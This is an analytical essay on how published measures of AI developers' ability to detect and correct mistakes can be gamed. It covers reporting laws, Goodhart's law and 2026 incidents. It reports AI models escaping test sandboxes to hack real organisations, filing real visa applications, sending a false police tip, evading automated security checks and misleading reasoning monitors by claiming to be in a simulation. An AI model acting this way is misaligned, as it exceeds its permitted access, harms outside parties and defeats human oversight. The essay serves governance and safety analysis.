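# How published measures of AI developers' ability to correct mistakes can be gamed

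## The measures by which AI developers are judged

Correctability is how well an AI developer, or society, can notice, stop and repair mistakes that AI systems make or that people make with them, and tell those affected. The term covers small failures too, but most of the interest in it comes from grave ones. If people can notice and undo a serious mistake, they can fix the system before a worse failure happens. If nobody notices the mistake, or the damage can't be repaired, safety depends on getting everything right the first time.

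*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two mistakes that illustrate what correction involves, both disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. In the first, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. In the second, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The company caught both mistakes, but an outsider would also want to know how many it has missed and whether the next one will also take two months to find.

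Nobody outside an AI company can look up how well it corrects its mistakes, because the evidence sits in its logs and internal messages. Governments, campaign groups and forecasters therefore rely on measures, which are published numbers or grades that stand for something harder to observe. Events in summer 2026 showed the need for such measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Only a handful of cases were disclosed, but many of the companies' own researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened.

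*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" that legislators face under this uncertainty. If a government acts early, it may lock in rules that do not work, and if it waits, it may leave people exposed. The study presents California's frontier AI law as an attempt to ease the dilemma by making developers produce evidence that public bodies can check.

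### Four kinds of measure

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that people had set for it, though the exact definition varies between laws and databases. An incident count is the number of events in a given period that fit the chosen definition and that somebody found and reported. For official counts, developers supply the data and a government office publishes the total. For public databases, journalists and volunteers supply most of the data and the database's operator publishes the count. Both kinds of count miss events that nobody finds, and AI systems now do much of the work of finding them. CyberScoop reports that Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because of the volume of data.

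Time to patch is the time from a starting date to the repair, usually given as an average or median over many flaws. The starting date can be the day the flaw first had an effect, the day the developer discovered it, or the day someone reported it, and the choice can change the result a great deal. The same is true of notification times. In the Philadelphia case, the police learned of the error more than two months after the tip but at most a couple of weeks after Anthropic discovered it. The developer holds nearly all the dates and often publishes the figure itself. An outside researcher who reports a flaw knows the date of the report and, with some retesting, roughly when the flaw stopped working, so a tracker can build a partial figure from researchers' records.

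A disclosure rate is the number of incidents, flaws or test results that a developer made public or reported to an authority, divided by the number it knew about. Anyone can count the first number, but only the developer can count the second unless an auditor or a court gets access. Outside groups that publish a disclosure rate therefore usually rely on an estimate or the developer's word.

A scorecard combines a developer's scores on a list of indicators into one number or letter, using weights that the grader chooses. Campaign groups or research centres usually publish these scorecards, relying mainly on developers' own documents and answers to questionnaires. One example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. For an edition that draws on documents up to October 2025, the institute searched for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and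 recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also printed what developers told it. OpenAI cited its rollback of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year.

### Reporting rules in December 2026

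Most of the official data will come from reports that the law requires developers to make. Three US states have passed closely related reporting laws. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty covers only a "critical safety incident". In Illinois that means one of four things:

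- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
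- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

That is a high bar, and many real events may fall below it.

The deadlines below come from CounselStack's copy of California's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* and the Illinois act.

| Law | In force | Report due | If death or serious injury is imminent | First yearly summary |
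|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Already | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours | From 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has facts enough for a reasonable belief | 24 hours | By 1 January 2029 |

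The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. The ordinary report goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new digital office in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. None of the three states counts the ordinary deadline from the date of the incident, so if an event with the Philadelphia timetable did qualify, the two months before anyone noticed it would not count against the developer. New York and Illinois do not let a developer delay the deadline by declining to reach a formal conclusion about facts it already has, which the word "discovery" might allow in California.

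The public will see little of these reports, which all three states exempt from their public records laws. Each state promises the governor and legislators a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that officials reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's first summary may give the number of critical safety incidents the state reviewed, but it probably won't identify the developers involved. Members of the public can submit reports as well as developers, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for both. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large developers must register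 by 1 January.

Some further details matter to anyone who plans to use the state totals:

- **Contents of a report.** The forms must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statutes do not require a repair date, so the state data may never yield a time to patch.
- **Federal substitutes.** Each state can let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule instead. New York then still requires copies of the federal reports. California and Illinois do not, and their totals could fall simply because developers had switched channels.
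- **Penalties.** Illinois can fine only large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for failing to report: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. From 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice lets them show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reports must include a timeline, the harm, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause.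 The EU's AI Office could in principle work out time to patch from these reports. The American states could not do so from the fields they require.

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but the Commission can also demand documents, order corrective measures and fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission says that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that will hold in practice.

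As of mid-September, US federal law imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, point out that a company that discovers something alarming in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public. Hoefer writes that in October the White House's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process.

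### The October 2026 federal definitions

The day after the task force gave Michael that job, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary federal guidance. The guidance uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI. It matters for measurement mainly because of two definitions.

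*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one or more AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident need not harm anyone or affect anyone outside the company.

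A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

This definition is far broader than the ones the states use. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, even though they injured no one. But the definition leaves room for judgement, because someone has to decide whether an action was "significant", and operators' policies can be "implicit" as well as explicit. Two honest developers with identical logs could therefore report different totals. The agencies tell developers to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. The last three of the guidance's ten practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly.

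### Databases and scorecards

Several public collections of AI incidents already exist, and none depends on these laws. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers incidents from news reports. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission wants its own incident monitoring to align with the OECD's framework where possible. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs, takes submissions from the public and links each incident to press coverage. The AIAAIC Repository collects incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm.

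Some of these measures are scorecards. The AI Safety Index grades leading developers on a broad list of safety practices. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well developers manage risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started, scores how much developers reveal about their models.

### Who acts on the numbers

These measures put pressure on developers because outsiders act on them. Reporters usually get to an incident first, and after the Philadelphia episode they could quote a police department's criticism of the delay. Business customers can compare vendors' records before signing a contract, and Hoefer expects insurers to use incident reports to learn which controls reduce risk.

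A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in the autumn of 2026, so the rule will soon matter more to AI developers. Legislators also respond to incidents. Congress has debated stronger controls since July, when OpenAI said that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face. One bill would make developers report attempts by their systems to evade human oversight.

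Forecasters are a smaller audience, but they rely on published numbers more than anyone, because they need something to settle their questions. They might ask, for example, how many critical safety incidents California's first yearly summary will contain, and the answer depends on what developers choose to report.

AI developers know that plaintiffs and prosecutors could read their incident reports. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this information could be as useful in a lawsuit or prosecution as it is in preventing the next incident.

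## Why a measure loses its meaning when it becomes a target

A developer that worries about lawsuits, lost sales or fines has a reason to care about its published numbers as well as its mistakes. It can improve the numbers by correcting more mistakes, but gaming them is often easier. Gaming means improving a measure without improving what it stands for, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it stood for once rewards or punishments depend on it.

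### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals could explain some of this, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

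At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a steady statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark comes from his paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which describes Britain's experience with a new monetary system after 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He meant the line as a joke and later said it rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

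Goodhart also noticed that the authorities who set a target want to claim success. They may change their own behaviour to meet the target, or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. A state office that has told legislators its AI reporting law is working would face the same temptation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). He argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the number will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The second half of that claim goes further than Goodhart's. For example, some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Officers could make the rate misleading by leaving complaints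 unrecorded, or by recording them only after solving them. They could also distort the justice process itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he probably had not committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but it came from very different institutions. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific test questions. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though officials guarded the voting process far more carefully. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything until recently.

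The wording people usually quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from the grade about any particular student.

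AI researchers have seen the same thing on a leaderboard that ranks question-answering systems partly on how well they explain their answers. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, asked people to rate ten of the ranked systems. The automatic scores correlated poorly with the human ratings, and they became less informative the more researchers used them.

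### Four ways the link can break

"Goodhart's law" covers several problems that need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides them into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first three can happen even when everyone is honest.

The regressional variant comes from noise. Any imperfect measure is the true quantity plus some error, so picking the highest scorers also favors those with lucky errors. Suppose a developer's measured time to patch is ten days shorter than average, and half of the variance between developers is due to luck, such as which flaws turned up that year. If both skill and luck follow a normal distribution, the best guess is that the developer is only five days faster than average. Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems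 in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score. These claims are compatible, since a reader can discount all the top scores by the right amount and still not know which developers were lucky.

In the extremal variant, the measure works over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Suppose that among AI vendors reporting between 5 and 50 incidents a year, those reporting fewer are safer. A customer who learns this and chooses a vendor that reports none may get one that doesn't monitor its systems. This can happen even if the vendor hides nothing. The failure is harder to anticipate than noise because it doesn't show up in data from the 5-to-50 range.

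In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. Suppose that developers who publish many incident reports also tend to repair flaws quickly, because a strong safety team does both. A state agency sees the pattern and sends every developer a clerk to help write reports. Developers publish more reports, but their safety teams are no stronger, so they don't repair flaws any faster.

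The adversarial variant needs someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant. The name comes from a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A tracker that gave developers credit for each flaw fixed after release would encourage similar behavior, since a developer could leave easy flaws in a product and fix them later for credit. Gaming the tracker would not require much malice, since an engineer with a quota may simply start with the flaws that are quickest to close.

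The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that, in this classification, "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since Goodhart was describing a change that followed pressure, while luck inflates the top score even if nobody knows that a ranking exists. But anyone who reads a tracker has to consider both pressure and luck. If last year's best developer falls to fourth place, the drop may mean that its gaming has been exposed, or just that it was lucky last year.

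### A small model of effort

High stakes can help or harm a measure, and a simple model can show when they do each. The model follows the approach of economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 analysed jobs with several tasks, some much easier for an employer to measure than others.

Suppose a developer divides its effort between real repair, *a*, and appearance, *b*. Appearance is anything that raises the score without fixing a flaw, such as filing incidents under a milder name. A unit of repair adds one point to the published score, and a unit of appearance adds *k* points:

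score = a + kb

Appearance also does some damage, because a renamed incident is harder for the people who could fix it to find. Call the damage per unit *h*:

true correctability = a − hb

Each point on the score is worth *w* to the developer in sales, good press or avoided penalties. Effort costs (a² + b²)/2, which means that each extra unit costs more than the one before. The developer therefore chooses *a* and *b* to make this as large as possible:

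w(a + kb) − (a² + b²)/2

At the margin, each unit of repair earns the developer *w* and costs *a*, so the developer adds repair until *a* = *w*. Each unit of appearance earns *wk* and costs *b*, so the developer adds appearance until *b* = *wk*. Substituting these values into the two equations gives a score of *w*(1 + *k*²) and true correctability of *w*(1 − *hk*).

Higher stakes improve true correctability if *hk* is below 1, so the target works despite some gaming, but they reduce it if *hk* is above 1. The table uses h = 0.3.

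| Points per unit of appearance (k) | Stakes (w) | Repair (a) | Appearance (b) | Published score | True correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 17 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 34 | −0.4 |

The developer would be at zero if nobody rewarded the score, so with k = 4 the tracker does more harm than good. Doubling the stakes doubles the published score in both cases, and nobody could tell from the score alone which case they were in. The worse outcome also has a much higher score, 17 compared with 5.

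These numbers depend on the generous assumption that work on appearance never takes people away from repair, so the developer does as much repair at k = 4 as at k = 2. In a small safety team, the same engineers may do both jobs. If the cost depends on total effort, (a + b)²/2, the developer puts all its effort into whichever activity earns more points per unit. For any k above 1, that activity is appearance, so repair falls to zero and true correctability is −hkw. With k = 2 and w = 1, true correctability is −0.6 instead of 0.4.

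The model is also too harsh in assuming that the developer cares only about its score. Manheim and Garrabrant represent an incentive by adding the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goal. Suppose the developer also values each unit of true correctability at 1, with separate costs for the two kinds of effort and *k* = 4. With no stakes, it puts all its effort into repair and reaches a true correctability of 1. Small stakes raise this slightly, to 1.075 at *w* = 0.075, because faking is not yet worth the damage it does. Beyond that point the developer starts to work on appearance as well, and once *w* passes 0.45, true correctability is lower than it was with no tracker. A measure might therefore work well for years while few people act on it, then start to do harm when insurers and regulators begin to rely on it.

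### When the law bites hard, weakly or not at all

A related question leaves out effort and strategy. If a customer picks the developers with the highest scores, how good are those developers likely to be? In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measure as the true goal plus an error, and prove that the answer depends on how often very large errors occur.

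If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and the measure stays useful even when selection is strict. In distributions with thick tails, huge errors turn up now and then. The highest scores then come mostly from these errors, and picking the very top scorers may be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit for the thick-tailed case. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be unwise to select a smaller group than about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and picking the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, by their formula, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to pick one candidate out of billions.

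There are not many frontier developers, but a customer who picks the best of eight is selecting the top 12.5 percent, which is already past the thick-tailed limit for a correlation of 0.99. Few published measures of AI safety are likely to be close to that accurate.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and defines four possible outcomes.

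| Outcome | What happens as people select for ever higher scores |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation between measure and goal fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

In the benign case, the score no longer separates the very best developers from one another, but choosing a high scorer is still a good idea. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are related.

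In their example of the strong case, the errors are thick-tailed and the largest ones tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so a very high score is a bad sign. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tail of the error is thinner. Doubling the cut-off score eventually cuts the expected goal to about a quarter with one setting, and to an eighth with a thinner tail. The relationship between the errors and the goal can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

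This result is worrying for incident counts. A developer that hardly monitors its systems will find few incidents, so the developers with the worst practice get the errors that most improve their scores. That looks more like the strong case than the benign one, although nobody has measured the errors well enough to be sure. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common thick tails are in real measures. They also leave out adversaries, so a developer actively trying to raise its score could make the problem worse than their results suggest.

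### Questions to ask of any measure

Estimating *k*, *h* or the tail of an error is rarely possible for a real tracker, but asking five simpler questions will reveal many of the same problems.

Gaming is harder to detect when the organization being measured is the only source of the data. England's health service set waiting-time targets for emergency departments in the 2000s. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that official figures had 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. Patients may misremember, or start the clock earlier than the hospital does, so gaming may not explain the whole gap. But nobody would have known about the gap if the hospitals had been the only source. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test. A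 developer's own incident count has no such check unless researchers, customers or auditors also keep records.

Many measures are fractions, and it is often easier to shrink the denominator than to raise the numerator. If police solve 60 of 100 reported burglaries, their clearance rate is 60 percent. If they fail to record 25 of the unsolved ones, the rate rises to 80 percent (60 of 75), even though they have solved no more burglaries. AI developers can inflate their disclosure rates in the same way, because they usually control the denominator.

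*Is relabelling easier than repairing?* This is a practical way of asking how large *k* is. Campbell describes a well-publicised American crackdown on crime that mainly led police to record fewer crimes and move others into less serious categories. English hospitals under pressure over waiting times put stretchers in hallways and classified them as beds. An AI developer can decide in a few minutes that an agent's uninstructed action was not "significant" enough to be a control incident, whereas finding out why the agent did it could take weeks.

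A pass mark encourages developers to focus on cases close to it. With a 30-day limit on repairs, a developer has reason to fix a flaw on day 29 before one on day 31, which has already missed the limit. Thomas and Uminsky also describe Soviet factory managers who would beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25, because they feared that a very good year would lead to a harder target the next. A developer might hold back for the same reason if a tracker graded it on yearly improvement. Legal thresholds create similar incentives. A developer whose first estimate of property damage was slightly above Illinois's $1 billion threshold would have a strong reason to redo the estimate in the hope of getting a lower figure.

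Developers who know the date of a measurement in advance can clear their backlog the week before and let it build up again afterwards. They can also game the starting point. Campbell mentions rumours that some American education programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would seem to improve more by the second. Similarly, an AI developer that reported every doubtful case in its first yearly incident summary and only the clear ones in its second would appear to have become safer.

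## Incident counts: what is defined, looked for and found

An event adds to a published incident count only if somebody notices it, decides that it fits the definition and reports it. Many events drop out along the way, so the count an outsider can expect to see is a product of four numbers:

count = events × detection × classification × reporting

Detection is the chance that the developer notices an event. Classification is the chance that the developer decides a noticed event is reportable, and reporting is the chance that the developer then sends the report. The table compares two imaginary developers.

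| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 300 |
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Classification | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reporting | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected count | 27 | 4.5 |

B has three times as many events as A but looks six times safer. If B raised its detection rate to 0.6 and changed nothing else, its count would rise from 4.5 to 27. Newspapers could then truthfully report a sixfold increase in B's incident count, even though B would be no more dangerous than before.

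A developer can report every incident it believes it must and still publish a low count, because it seldom looks for incidents or because it interprets the definition of an incident narrowly. Deliberate concealment affects only the reporting of incidents.

The formula leaves out false alarms and double-counted events, and it gives only an average. If B's events are independent, its yearly count will fall between 2 and 7 about 85 percent of the time, so a drop from 7 to 2 could easily be luck.

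### Search effort: Anthropic's reviews in 2026

How many of its own incidents a developer detects depends largely on how much it looks for them, for instance on what share of its logs it reviews. Anthropic has published unusually full details of how much it searched and what it found.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, which it says it did because of the disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all such tests on the first day of the search. By the second day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The review covered 141,006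 test runs.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, noticed any of the incidents at the time. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic could therefore have honestly reported a count of zero to an incident tracker on 20 July.

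Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent in its first search to find the relevant transcripts (records of what a model did in each run). The agent missed a batch. Staff discovered this in August while assembling files for METR, which Anthropic had asked to review the incidents independently. The missing batch contained a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this run ended only when the model used up its computing budget, so nobody had stopped it.

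Anthropic then searched much more widely. In a follow-up in early September, it reported that the new scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

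Anthropic's count rose from zero to three to four within weeks. All four events had happened before the first search began, so the increase came entirely from searching.

The result of the wide scan is reassuring but limited. Anthropic's wording does not rule out less serious cases. The scan's designers already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again is only weak evidence that the scan would catch an unfamiliar one. AI reviewers can also be misled. Anthropic separately tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the incident it considers most worrying because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

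### What other developers found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search at Anthropic, which led Anthropic to contact Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, according to a statement by OpenAI (2026). Irregular also informed the other affected developers in late July. Google was the last to tell the public, in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes it as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

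OpenAI has come closest to matching Anthropic's review. On 16 September it published a reporting framework with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The company says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic for misalignment, so its detection has probably improved, and its count may rise for that reason alone.

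OpenAI, Google and Meta do not seem to have published how many runs they searched, so their counts are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Four incidents found in 481 million transcripts would suggest a much lower rate than four found in a quick look at a few thousand.

Detection can be much faster when someone watches a test while it runs. The UK's AI Security Institute began an evaluation of models from OpenAI and another developer on 25 July. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's January incident, by contrast, went unnoticed for around seven months.

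### Deciding whether an event counts

A developer can detect the signs of an incident but fail to classify them as one, as OpenAI did in June. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face breach. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The breach happened about two weeks later, and OpenAI learned of it a week after that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

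Deciding whether an event counts as an incident is harder when the definition is a legal one. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether a security breach was a "critical safety incident" under the California, New York and Illinois laws, which define the term identically. Three of the four categories require death, injury or massive damage, none of which the breach caused, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements, all of which an event must satisfy.

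| Wording in the laws | Argument for counting the breach | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information | They may just have used every means available, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it |
| outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, and OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company | The breach did happen during an evaluation, and a hacking evaluation at that |
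| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own could do more damage | Most improvements in capability have that effect, and this breach was a long way from mass injury |

They think the breach arguably meets the second element and that the third would be the hardest to meet. Overall, they conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report what they call the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

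The definition favours leaving events out. An event must meet every element to count, so a developer can exclude it by winning the argument on just one. Suppose a company's lawyers think an event is 70 percent likely to meet each of the first two elements and 30 percent likely to meet the third. If they treat the elements as independent, the chance that the law covers the event is about 15 percent, and the company could decide in good faith not to report it.

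Small differences in wording matter more because officials may never hear about borderline events that a developer decides don't qualify. A California report must explain why an incident qualifies (Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025)), but the law has no matching form for explaining why an event does not.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or raised the risk to the public without investigating it first. Reports are meant to produce that information, but these laws require a report only when the developer already has it. The Hugging Face case supports their objection. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that the agents had evaded automated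 security checks at both companies, though the agents made less effort to avoid humans. That finding makes the case that the event involved deception much stronger than it looked in July.

European law has a different gap. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main model behind the breach was an internal one it never released. The breach would more easily meet the voluntary federal definition of a control incident, because that definition requires no injury, deception or catastrophic risk, and a developer could hardly argue that a break-in at another company was not "significant".

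Narrow definitions can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with any reporting duty that applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or skip it.

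Companies have their own categories too, and an event can fall between them. Beginning in mid-May, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI knew about this for weeks before outside researchers documented it, but chose not to disclose it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the company's statement in full. In it, OpenAI explained that it had followed its security procedures for the Hugging Face breach, but had regarded the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, which it had traditionally written up in research publications. The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had no settled standard for such cases at the time, but the episode would be left out of an incident count whether or not OpenAI chose the category for convenience.

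A loose definition of an incident produces a high count. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That total includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have done any harm outside the companies. A few weeks later, OpenAI's disclosure page had 19 entries. The year's best-known incident might not have counted under the state laws.

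### Units and denominators

People who agree on what happened may still disagree about how many incidents to count. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta during its tests were all part of the same issue. The four companies announced them separately over seven weeks. A tracker could reasonably record one incident, because there was one faulty supplier, or four, because four developers were involved. It could also count the organisations whose systems the models entered, which would give Google and Anthropic at least three each.

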